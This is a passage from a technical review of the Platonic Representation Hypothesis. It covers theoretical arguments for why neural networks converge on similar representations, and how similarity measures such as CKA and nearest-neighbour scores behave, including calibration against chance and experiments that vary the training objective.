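So far the result concerns observations. To reach the events behind them, Huh and colleagues assume that observations map one to one onto events: each event always produces the same image, and no two events produce the same image. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the events they show, and their PMI is the same. If captions also map one to one onto events, an image network f_X and a language network f_Y must satisfy

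⟨f_X(x_a), f_X(x_b)⟩ − c_X = PMI(z_a, z_b) = ⟨f_Y(y_a), f_Y(y_b)⟩ − c_Y,

where x_a and y_a are the image and the caption of event z_a. The two networks have the same kernel, up to a constant, without either having received the other's data.

Huh and colleagues tested this on colour. They measured how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs, and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that those with high PMI were close together. They also arranged 20 colour words this way, using similarities from two language models, one contrastive and one trained to predict missing words. All three arrangements roughly resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour. Because the predictive model's arrangement also fit, the result may extend beyond contrastive learners, though the test was small, with only 20 colours, and colour is an unusually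 orderly domain.

The argument has a technical gap because inner products cannot reproduce every possible table of PMI values. Huh and colleagues prove that inner products can reproduce the PMI values if the world is sufficiently smooth, but their condition requires that no two different events occur together more often than chance. The red and orange in the example above would violate it. They acknowledge that the condition is strict and expect it can be relaxed.

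A more serious limitation for the question of objectives is that the derivation compares only learners with the same kind of objective. Even within that family, the kernel depends on what counts as occurring together, so it describes the world as a particular objective samples it. Breakfast and dinner rarely fall within the same minute but often within the same day, so changing the time window changes their PMI. SimCLR, an image-training method that Huh and colleagues include in this family, pairs two altered copies of a photograph, so its kernel depends on the alterations, as in Luthra and colleagues' analysis.

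### Missing information and narrow tasks

Real captions do not map one to one onto images. Huh and colleagues give the example of the word "apple", which doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green. Suppose red apples, green apples and limes each make up 10% of events. Green apples and limes form 3% of nearby pairs, while red apples and limes form only 0.5%. In images, green apples and limes then have a PMI of log 3, or about 1.1, and red apples and limes have a PMI of log 0.5, or about −0.7. In text, "apple" covers both colors, so it has a frequency of 20% and forms 3.5% of pairs with "lime", which gives a PMI of log 1.75, or about 0.56. The language network has one value where the image network has two different ones, so adding a constant cannot make them match.

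A longer caption can add a missing detail such as the apple's colour, but Huh and colleagues doubt that language can fully convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or that an image can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the information shared by the two inputs and the capacity of each network limit how closely the representations can agree. In a preliminary test, they had a language model summarise detailed image descriptions at several lengths, and longer captions led to closer agreement between language and vision networks.

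This weaker version is more plausible, but it allows networks to differ in whatever information only one of them receives, and that information can be important. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) gives the example of sarcasm, where tone of voice and facial expression can reverse the meaning of the words. Forcing a text representation and an audio representation to agree could remove the information that reveals the sarcasm.

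Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that have to perform well on many tasks. Special-purpose systems, such as a network that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane, may have little in common, and either might do best with shortcuts or with a representation "detached from reality". Park's angle network, which can do without the scale of the map, is therefore not a counterexample to the hypothesis. But this limit also means the hypothesis gives little reason to expect a tool built on a general model to work on a narrow one, even if both models concern the same part of the world.

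### What general agents must encode

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals has encoded how its environment works, regardless of its architecture or training.

In their setting, the agent can see the full state of an environment with finitely many states, whose rules never change and in which every state is reachable from every other. It receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or achieving either of two alternatives. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, the chance that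 a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and observe which alternative it pursues. For example, a button might sometimes open a door, and the agent can aim either for the door to open at most k times in n presses or for it to open more than k times. A competent agent pursues the more likely alternative, so the value of k at which it switches indicates how often the button works. If the true probability is 0.5, the choices of a perfect agent with goals of depth 51 give an estimate accurate to within 0.1. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the estimate is still accurate to within about 0.14.

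The theorem depends on the depth of the goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next state, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Similarly, for the walker on a line, predicting whole sequences required more distinctions than making single predictions. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell with depth at about the predicted rate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

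Richens and colleagues' theorem strongly supports task-independence in the sense of presence, because two sufficiently general agents in the same environment must both encode its transition probabilities, even if they learned from different objectives. But the theorem recovers these probabilities from an agent's behaviour and does not constrain its activations, so the two agents could have entirely different kernels. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem does not show whether an agent uses these probabilities to plan.

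The knowledge an agent needs depends on what it has to do. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved earlier that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Achieving many goals in an unchanging environment requires less. If two variables change at the same moment, the transition probabilities need not determine which one affects the other, and the agent can succeed without knowing. The results for general agents are therefore consistent with the task-relative view. They show that when the demands are broad enough, every agent that meets them needs the same knowledge of the world.

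### Natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that a wide variety of minds will converge on certain concepts, called natural abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, describes an abstraction as a compact summary of the information relevant to prediction. *Natural Abstractions* separates the claim that minds will converge from Wentworth's mathematical account of which abstractions are natural. In that account, natural abstractions summarise information that appears redundantly in many parts of the world.

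For example, any two moderately large regions of a gas at equilibrium have almost the same temperature. Once you know that temperature, also knowing the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one region barely helps you predict those in a distant region.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn these two properties into conditions for translating between minds. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity in the agent's model of the world (and not an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary). Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

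- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions, mediation and redundancy, is called a *natural latent*. The conditions are sufficient for Alice's variable Λ to be a function of Bob's. Bob's variable also has to satisfy mediation, so any information that X₁ and X₂ share must pass through it. By redundancy, X₁ and X₂ share the value of Λ, so Bob's variable determines it. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. If Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases, each observation must determine it.

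Bob's variable can be translated into Alice's, but not necessarily the reverse, because Bob's may contain detail that Alice's lacks. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other.

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version of their theorem. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails was more common in each. Unless the coin is almost fair, both batches have the same majority. On average, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, and the theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. If each batch were a single flip, neither would reveal much about the bias, so the bias would fail the redundancy condition. Many distributions have no useful natural latent.

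The assumptions limit how much convergence this explains. Alice and Bob must already make the same predictions about the same observables, but a network that outputs only the best action may make no such predictions. They must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Physics may favour dividing it by place and time, because most influences are local, but physicists also describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, which combines information from distant places. *Natural Abstractions* also criticises the research programme's progress and methods.

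Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. The translation may not be simple, and a linear probe may not be able to find it. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, but they offer this as an intuition rather than a theorem. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in practice, where methods that successfully translated one network's representations into another's did not reliably match up the individual concepts.

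### Agreement from common causes

Networks could also form similar representations for reasons other than modelling the same world. Huh and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Researchers often want AI systems to reason like people, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware, so existing networks are a biased sample of possible ones. Ramidi and Scharp add that similar training methods may impose a similar geometry on different data. They also point out that the data all come from one planet and are made by and for people. For example, ordinary photographs record only the wavelengths that human eyes detect, and sound recordings are tailored to human hearing.

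*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more similar to each other than trained ones were, which is evidence that architecture can cause similarity. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data statistics. A high similarity score therefore doesn't require any learning, but the similarity between trained models may still have a different source, since training could replace one kind of similarity with another. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) emphasises that the inputs used for the comparison also matter, because a representation depends on both the network and its input.

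It is also unclear how much agreement there is to explain. The PMI derivation predicts that whole kernels will match. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, conclude that after correcting for chance, networks mainly agree on which inputs are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this result leaves the weaker global similarity open to interpretation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that global convergence remains an open question.

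The best reply to the objection from shared data is that the world helps shape the data. Ramidi and Scharp quote the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who says that people describing a hike use words like "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because they encounter those things together. Patterns in text, like patterns in photographs, therefore come partly from patterns in the world. If a language network's representations match a vision network's because their data record the same things, the common cause is the world as people experience it. This explains why separate bodies of text and images would lead to similar representations, which shared training methods alone do not explain.

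Training on human data also limits what agreement between networks can show. Their common structure may reflect human interests and senses as well as the things people describe, and comparing more such networks would not separate these influences. Ramidi and Scharp suggest imagining an intelligence from another planet, with different senses and surroundings. If its representations aligned with ours, that would be much stronger evidence of a structure independent of human experience.

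### What the agreement is about

Ramidi and Scharp accept that representations align but deny that the shared structure represents the fundamental nature of reality. They separate five claims that Huh and colleagues conflate: that representations share a structure, that they share more of it over time, that the structure is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures reality at the most fundamental level. Evidence for the first four does not establish the fifth. For example, the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar positions relative to words for snakes and monsters, even though dragons do not exist. Lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to one that has been in hot water, so even accurate descriptions of experience may not describe anything fundamental.

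These examples are effective objections to the strong claim, but Huh and colleagues do not need it for most of their argument. They allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, even if it has no further physical meaning. A story about a dragon therefore counts as an event, and a network that learns how often dragons appear near treasure has learned something about the world that contains such stories. Huh and colleagues can still make the more modest claim that networks converge on the statistics of whatever produced their data, and this convergence would be enough to make representations task-independent.

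Fodor argued that correlation alone does not fix what a state represents. One response, teleosemantics, is that a state's content depends on its function. In the classical version, the function comes from evolution. An animal's internal state represents predators if responding to predators is what helped its ancestors survive. Neural networks have no such ancestry, but Landau and Keren point to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning can also give a state a function, provided that the state comes to contribute reliably to the system's success.

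On Shea's account, networks can represent things in the full philosophical sense, but the objective plays a larger role. Training determines what counts as success, so it also helps determine what a network's states are about. Two networks with identical kernels could then represent different things if their later layers use the same geometry for different purposes. Landau and Keren therefore think a stronger case for the hypothesis would have to identify the particular states that carry content, trace how later parts of the network use them, and explain how they contribute to the network's successes and failures on specific tasks.

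## Measuring how alike two networks' representations are

To compare two networks' representations, researchers first choose a set of inputs. Two vision networks can receive the same photographs, but a vision network and a language network need paired inputs, such as photographs and their captions. The researchers then choose a layer from each network, record its activations for every input, and compute a similarity score. Finally, they work out what score unrelated representations would get, which for some measures is far above zero.

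The inputs, the measure and the baseline can each change the result. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether networks converge, largely because they chose them differently, even though many of the researchers studied the same networks.

### What each measure compares

Let X be a table of activations with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of the d units in the first network's layer. Let Y be the same table for the second network, whose layer may have a different width. *Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, first subtracts the average from each column and then computes

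CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. The numerator measures how strongly the units of one network vary together with the units of the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Comparing the two networks' centred kernels entry by entry gives the same number. Two networks therefore score highly if they agree on how similar each pair of inputs is.

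CKA ignores rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale, but it is affected by stretching in one direction. It gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose two networks both encode the size and colour of objects as uncorrelated features. In the first, size has a variance of 9 and colour has a variance of 1, and in the second these variances are swapped. The networks encode the same information, but their CKA is only (9×1 + 1×9) / (9² + 1²), or 0.22. Now suppose both networks encode size with a variance of 9, but the first also encodes colour with a variance of 1, while the second instead encodes an unrelated property, such as texture, with a variance of 1. Their CKA is 9² / (9² + 1²), or 0.99, although they share only one feature. This is why Lampinen and colleagues' network looked so much like one that computed only the easy feature.

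*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) is closely related to CKA. It ranks all pairs of inputs by the distance between their representations in each network, then correlates the two rankings. It ignores the sizes of the distances but counts every pair equally, including pairs of unrelated inputs.

The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* considers only the inputs closest to each input. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in the first network, and N_Y(i) is the same for the second, the score is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

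mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

This score doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours, their distances or the arrangement of everything further away. If two networks place a photograph of a beagle nearest to the same ten photographs of dogs, the score for the beagle is perfect, even if one network places dogs near cats and the other places them near cars.

*Model stitching* tests whether one network can work with another's activations. Researchers take the first j layers of a network f and the layers after layer j of a network g, and train only a simple connecting map h between them, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant:

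F(x) = g_after j( h( f_up to j(x) ) ).

If the stitched network F performs well on g's task, the activations of f contain the information that the later layers of g use, and h can convert it into a form that those layers can use. Stitching ignores rotation and stretching, so it would find a perfect match between the two networks that encode size and colour with different variances. It also ignores any information that the later layers of g don't use. Stitching f into g may therefore work even if stitching g into f doesn't, for example if f encodes everything that g does and more.

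Huh and colleagues review several stitching experiments. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) stitched a network trained to classify objects to one trained to classify scenes, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones, as expected if later layers depend more on the task. Other researchers connected a vision network to a language model with a single linear map, and the combination could caption images and answer questions about them. These results show that the networks encode compatible information, but not that they arrange it in the same way, because the trained map may have to rearrange it considerably.

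### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend towards agreement, even between networks of the same kind. They considered CKA too strict because it counts the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and that similarity may not matter. They used the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10 instead.

In one comparison, researchers gave 78 vision networks the same 1,000 photographs of places and tested each network on 19 classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if the network did at least 80% as well as the best one. Networks that solved more tasks had representations more similar to each other's than weak networks did. However, 60 of the 78 were convolutional networks trained contrastively on different sets of images, some of them synthetic, so the comparison varied the training data much more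 than the training objective.

Huh and colleagues also compared language models with vision networks, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each pair of networks, they computed the score for every pair of layers and kept the highest. Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of the vision networks. Similarity was highest for CLIP, a vision network trained to match images with captions, and it fell after CLIP was trained further to classify images. The drop suggests that the training objective matters, although the further training also changed the data.

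The highest score between a language model and a vision network was 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that the two networks shared, on average, fewer than two of each input's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between this score and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

### What unrelated representations would score

A score of 0.16 is low, but well above chance. If two representations are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one is equally likely to be any of the other n − 1 inputs. The chance that it is also among the input's k neighbours in the other is therefore k/(n − 1), regardless of the width of the layers. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, unrelated networks would score 10/1,023 on average, or about 0.01.

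Chance affects CKA much more. Suppose both layers have width d, and their activations are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Gröger and colleagues prove that the numerator of CKA, after dividing the tables by n − 1 to turn them into covariances, averages d²/(n − 1). This is d × r, where r = d/(n − 1). If the true covariances were known, each factor in the denominator would be √d. But chance correlations between a network's own units raise it to about √(d(1 + r)), so

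CKA ≈ dr / (d(1 + r)) = r / (1 + r).

When the width is one less than the number of inputs, r is 1, and two unrelated layers have a CKA of about 0.5. This happens because random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles to one another. In both networks, each input is then similar only to itself, so the two kernels are much alike.

| Width of both layers | Chance CKA with 1,024 inputs | Chance CKA with 10,000 inputs |
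|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 1,023 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Layer width also inflates CKA when two networks have something in common. Gröger and colleagues give an example in which each network's activations mix a shared signal with independent noise. If the signal accounts for half the variance in each network, the true CKA is 0.25. But as the layers grow wider with the number of inputs fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1.

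The activations of real networks are correlated, so their chance scores are usually lower than these and have no simple formula. Using many more inputs than units reduces the problem. Some versions of CKA correct for this bias directly, but they don't correct for choosing the best layers.

### Reporting the best of many layers

Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. With 24 layers in one network and 32 in the other, this is the highest of 768 scores, which would be above average by luck even if the networks were unrelated. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about three standard deviations above the average. Scores for neighbouring layers are similar, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it still grows with the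 number of layers.

For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, this inflation is small. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, the standard deviation for unrelated networks is about 0.001 if the inputs contribute independently, so the best of 768 scores would be about 0.013 instead of 0.01, and selection cannot explain a score of 0.16. CKA is more vulnerable because its chance scores are already high. Larger networks tend to be wider and deeper, so both kinds of inflation can make CKA rise with network size even if the representations don't become more alike.

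Gröger and colleagues correct for both by breaking the pairing between the inputs. They randomly reassign the captions to the images, recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, just as in the original analysis. They use the same reassignment for all layers, and repeat the process a few hundred times. If τ is the threshold that only about 5% of these highest scores exceed, and s is the highest score with the correct pairing, the calibrated score is

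s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

For example, if a pair of networks has a CKA of 0.65 and the threshold τ is 0.60, the calibrated score is only 0.125. A nearest-neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013 falls only to 0.15. The best layers need to be chosen again after each reassignment, because Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still inflated the score.

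Ordinary shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If the inputs are grouped, such as ten photographs of each of a hundred species, researchers have to shuffle in a way that preserves the groups.

A correct shuffle tests whether the agreement depends on the pairing, but it can't show whether training produced that agreement. Two untrained vision networks will usually both place nearly identical photographs close together, and this agreement would still count as real after calibration. To isolate the effect of training, researchers still need to compare the networks before and after it, as Halvagal and colleagues did.

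### Whether agreement rises with capability

The hypothesis requires two networks to be more similar than chance and to become more similar as they improve, and the first can be true without the second. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison between language and vision on the same captioned images, using 12 language models and 17 vision networks (204 pairs). Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. Other measures that depend on the whole geometry also lost their trends, but the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85.

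Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because matching geometry implies matching neighbours, but not vice versa. The distances didn't match even among close neighbours. A version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby inputs showed no agreement after calibration.

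However, CKA and the nearest-neighbour score differ in two ways. CKA is global and depends on the sizes of similarities, whereas the nearest-neighbour score is local and depends only on which inputs are related. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* separates these differences by adding a global measure that depends only on which inputs are linked. For each network, it finds the *minimum spanning tree*, the n − 1 links that connect all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common.

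This score was above chance for all of the same 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968. The paper concludes that networks converge on relations at both local and global scales.

The evidence for shared global structure is weaker than it appears, because the minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree. The rest join larger groups, and agreement on those would be evidence of shared global structure, but the overall score doesn't separate the two kinds of link. The two scores may be highly correlated partly because they count many of the same links.

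To test agreement on distances, the paper reduces the credit for each shared link according to how much the two networks disagree about its length. If D_X and D_Y are the lengths in the two networks, each rescaled to a common range, a shared link counts for

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ),

where τ now sets the tolerance. A 10% difference in length reduces the credit to 0.91 if τ = 1, to 0.39 if τ = 0.1, and to almost nothing if τ = 0.01. For the local measure, average agreement fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value at these three settings. The global measure fell by similar amounts.

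The relationship between model size and agreement also weakened under the stricter test. This is more informative than the lower scores, which any stricter test would produce. Within families of language models, the rank correlation between size and local agreement fell from 0.74 at the most tolerant setting to 0.29 at the strictest, and the correlation for global agreement fell from 0.65 to 0.13. Larger models' representations are thus more alike in which inputs they relate, but there is much less evidence that they are more alike in how far apart those inputs are.

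### How fine the agreement is

Calling the ten nearest neighbours "local" can be misleading if there are only about a thousand inputs, because ten is then about 1% of the collection, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave*. If the collection contains only a few photographs of cars, a car may have the same neighbours in a vision network and a language model simply because nothing else is closer. With many more cars, its nearest neighbour in the vision network might be a car in the same pose, while its nearest neighbour in the language model might be a caption about the same make.

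Koepke and colleagues tested this by keeping the original queries and enlarging the collection that the neighbours came from. With 1,024 images and captions, a language model and DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, scored 0.135 for ten neighbours and 0.058 for one. With 15 million, the scores were 0.008 and 0.001. The scores also dropped with other networks and with much more detailed captions. When the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection, agreement stayed about the same as the collection grew.

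The score fell much less for networks of the same kind. As the collection grew to a million, the score for the single nearest neighbour stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of the same language model, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. DINOv2 and CLIP agreed less than two sizes of DINOv2 did, but their agreement was much more stable than agreement between language and vision. DINOv2 and CLIP both process images but have different objectives, so this result suggests that a change of objective can reduce fine agreement without eliminating it, and that the kind of input matters more. One pair is not enough to establish this generally, and the two networks also differ in their training data.

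Both studies that found convergence after calibration used the original 1,024 captioned images. Their results show that networks sort inputs into similar broad groups, but not that they make similar fine distinctions within those groups. On this point, Koepke and colleagues dispute the description of the similarity as local, but they don't contradict the measurements.

Findings about global structure conflict more directly. Gröger and colleagues found little evidence of global convergence after calibration, but Koepke and colleagues found substantial global similarity using the same calibration. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images with new, more detailed captions, calibrated CKA between language models and DINOv2 rose from 0.66 to 0.82 as the captions grew longer, and RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64.

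Part of the difference comes from the captions, because the original ones are short and often leave out most of what an image shows. The studies also differ in emphasis. Gröger and colleagues mainly asked whether similarity rises with capability, while these figures describe how much similarity there is. Calibrated CKA can be high for all language models without being higher for the more capable ones.

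The choice of global measure matters too. Koepke and colleagues used images from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, to compare how well language networks agree with vision networks and how well vision networks agree with each other. Agreement between language and vision was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision networks when measured with CKA, but only 51–58% with RSA. Three directions of variation accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. With only those three directions kept in each network, the rank correlation between distances was 0.75. Including all the other directions reduced it to 0.55. Two vision networks still agreed when the other directions were included, so those directions weren't just noise.

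Agreement rose with caption length only up to 100–250 words, even though the longest captions had about 500. Koepke and colleagues conclude that missing information isn't the main reason for the remaining gap, and that language models and vision networks organise details differently. The plateau shows that more description of the kind they generated doesn't help, but the captions may still lack information that is in the image. Even a long caption can leave out the exact texture of a surface or the position of every leaf.

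### Several captions for one image

Captions do not map one to one onto images, so Koepke and colleagues tested how the scores change when a caption has several images or an image has several captions. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.119 with one image per caption to 0.012 with 12. Adding captions to each image had a similar effect.

The nearest-neighbour score can drop like this even when the networks' representations are no less alike. When there are 12 images of the same scene, a vision network's nearest neighbours for one of them will mostly be the other 11. The language model has only one caption for that scene, so its nearest neighbours must come from other scenes. The two sets cannot match, even if both networks represent the relationships between scenes in the same way. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this by computing CKA and RSA on the same activations, and both stayed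 nearly constant. The nearest-neighbour score is therefore unsuitable for data with several captions per image, unless researchers first correct for the difference in density.

Averaging avoids this problem. *Many to Many Yet Convergent* (2025) averages the representations of several images of a concept, and of several captions for it, and reports that the averages match much more closely than the representations of individual images and captions do. This fits the finding that language and vision share coarse structure. Averaging the representations of several dog photographs keeps what the photographs have in common and removes details such as pose and background, on which the two kinds of network differ most.

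### Newer language models

If representations converge as models improve, newer language models should agree with vision networks more than the models of 2024 did. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line relating benchmark performance to nearest-neighbour agreement in 19 of the original models, then used it to predict the agreement of 36 newer ones. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as guessing the newer models' average every time, and negative for predictions worse than that.

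Whether the trend continued depended on the benchmark. R² was 0.49 for predicting Wikipedia text and 0.30 for choosing sensible endings to everyday descriptions, so the trend partly continued on those two. For science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, R² was between −0.58 and −1.75. The newer models were better at these tasks, but their representations were no more similar to DINOv2's. When Koepke and colleagues used calibrated CKA or RSA instead, the trend did not continue on any of the six benchmarks.

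The result for arithmetic and logic isn't strong evidence against convergence by itself, since a model can learn to solve equations without learning what photographs show. It matters more that the global measures failed on all six benchmarks. Koepke and colleagues tested the newer language models only against existing versions of DINOv2, which may limit how high agreement can go. They found the same plateau with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they didn't test whether agreement would rise again if the vision networks improved too.

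### Astronomy as an outside check

A similarity score shows whether two networks agree, but not whether they have both learned anything accurate. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) proposes using galaxies to test this. Astronomers can reconcile different instruments' observations of the same galaxy in a single physical account. The galaxy's shape, motion and chemical composition all result from the same stars, gas, dust and underlying distribution of matter. Physics therefore provides a reference, independent of the networks, for judging their representations.

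*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) tests 36 trained models on four datasets in which different surveys observed the same objects. It distinguishes geometric alignment from *scientific alignment*. Geometric alignment includes agreement on which objects are neighbours and on the overall pattern of distances between them. Two representations are scientifically aligned if the same predictor of a physical quantity works for both surveys. For example, a formula that uses one survey's representation to estimate how far away a galaxy is would also have to work on the other's.

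Geometric alignment between the astronomy models didn't identify the layers that were best for predicting physical quantities, and it didn't make the models' final representations interchangeable for scientific purposes. This may be partly because the surveys differ in wavelength, resolution and sensitivity, and so record different information. If a survey barely detects the light that reveals a galaxy's age, a model can't recover that age accurately from the survey's data, however it represents them.

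Two networks can score as highly similar even when a formula that reads a physical quantity from one direction in the first network fails on the second. CKA is 1 for two representations that differ only by a rotation, but the rotation moves the quantity to a different direction. Nearest-neighbour agreement guarantees even less, because it compares only which inputs are closest to each other, not how far apart they are. CKA also gives most weight to the directions with the greatest variation, so two networks can score highly even if they represent a quantity differently, as long as that quantity affects their activations only slightly.

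## Changing the objective while the world stays the same

Existing networks usually differ in objective, training data and architecture together, so a similarity score can't show which of these made two networks alike or different. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) collected activations from 1,697 pretrained vision networks. They note that networks differing in any of these factors, or even only in random seed, can represent similar content in incompatible geometries. The most direct way to isolate the effect of the objective is to train new networks that differ in nothing else.

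To run this test, researchers train several networks on each objective, keeping the data source, architecture and training procedure fixed. Networks with the same objective differ only in their *seed*, the number that determines their random starting weights, so comparing them shows how much networks differ by chance. With two objectives and three seeds for each, there are six pairs with the same objective and nine with different ones. If the average CKA is 0.9 for the same-objective pairs and 0.6 for the others, the objective has changed the geometry. If it is 0.6 for both groups, changing the objective has made no more difference than changing the seed.

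The networks being compared must have learned their tasks, because a network that failed to learn would have different representations for that reason alone. The hardest part is changing the objective without changing anything else. A new task needs new correct answers in the training data. An agent that learns by acting collects its own data, so a different learning algorithm may take it to different parts of its environment. Good experiments control for these side effects.

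### Seven tasks on one map

Park's city networks come close to this ideal. The cities lie on a flat map, and their codes are random, so a code gives no clue to its city's location. Every network is a small six-layer transformer trained on 42 million lines of text, and only the task changes. Park trained networks with three different seeds on each of seven tasks, and each task tended to produce its own arrangement of the cities.

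| Task | What the network has to output | Arrangement after training on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Distance between two cities | Threads |
| Angle | Angle formed by three cities | A two-dimensional sheet |
| Perimeter | Perimeter of a shape with cities as corners | Often a two-dimensional sheet |
| Triangle area | Area of the triangle between three cities | Arcs |
| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another | Separate local clusters |
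| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of several others | A diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Whether two lines between cities cross | None, because the network failed to learn the task |

A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the networks for all six tasks that were learnable alone, though more cleanly for some tasks than for others. Yet the representations of networks trained on different tasks were only partly similar, with a CKA as low as 0.48 in the fifth layer. Little of this similarity is due to chance, because Park used 256 activations per city and about 4,500 cities, and unrelated random representations of that size would have a CKA of only about 0.05.

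The random seed also made a substantial difference, which complicates comparisons between tasks. The distance networks stood out most clearly, with low similarity to the others in every layer Park measured. The other tasks produced recognisably different shapes across seeds, but the differences between them are less sharp in their CKA scores.

The information these tasks require cannot explain why the distance and angle networks differ. To answer questions about arbitrary cities, both networks must represent where every city lies relative to the others. The angle network does not need the map's scale, but CKA ignores scale, so two networks that each contained only a plain flat map would have a CKA of 1. A linear probe cannot detect a missing scale either, because fitting the probe to known coordinates supplies it. The networks had learned much the same information but arranged it differently,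 and much of the difference was in directions that the probe didn't use.

The arrangements formed in roughly the first 15% of training and then barely changed, even as accuracy continued to improve, so the differences between them were not a sign of unfinished training.

### Agreement between networks with no task in common

Training on two tasks at once made the networks much more alike. In the fifth layer, CKA was above 0.84 for every combination of tasks that Park compared, even when the networks had no task in common. For networks trained on the same two tasks from different seeds, it was at least 0.89. Changing both tasks therefore made only slightly more difference than changing the seed.

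Park also averaged CKA between networks that had no training tasks in common. The average rose sharply when each network was trained on two tasks instead of one, then levelled off at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. In layer 3, it was still rising at three tasks. Networks could not learn the crossing task by itself, but they could learn it alongside any other task. Park suggests that the other task supplies a map of the cities, which the network can use to work out whether lines cross.

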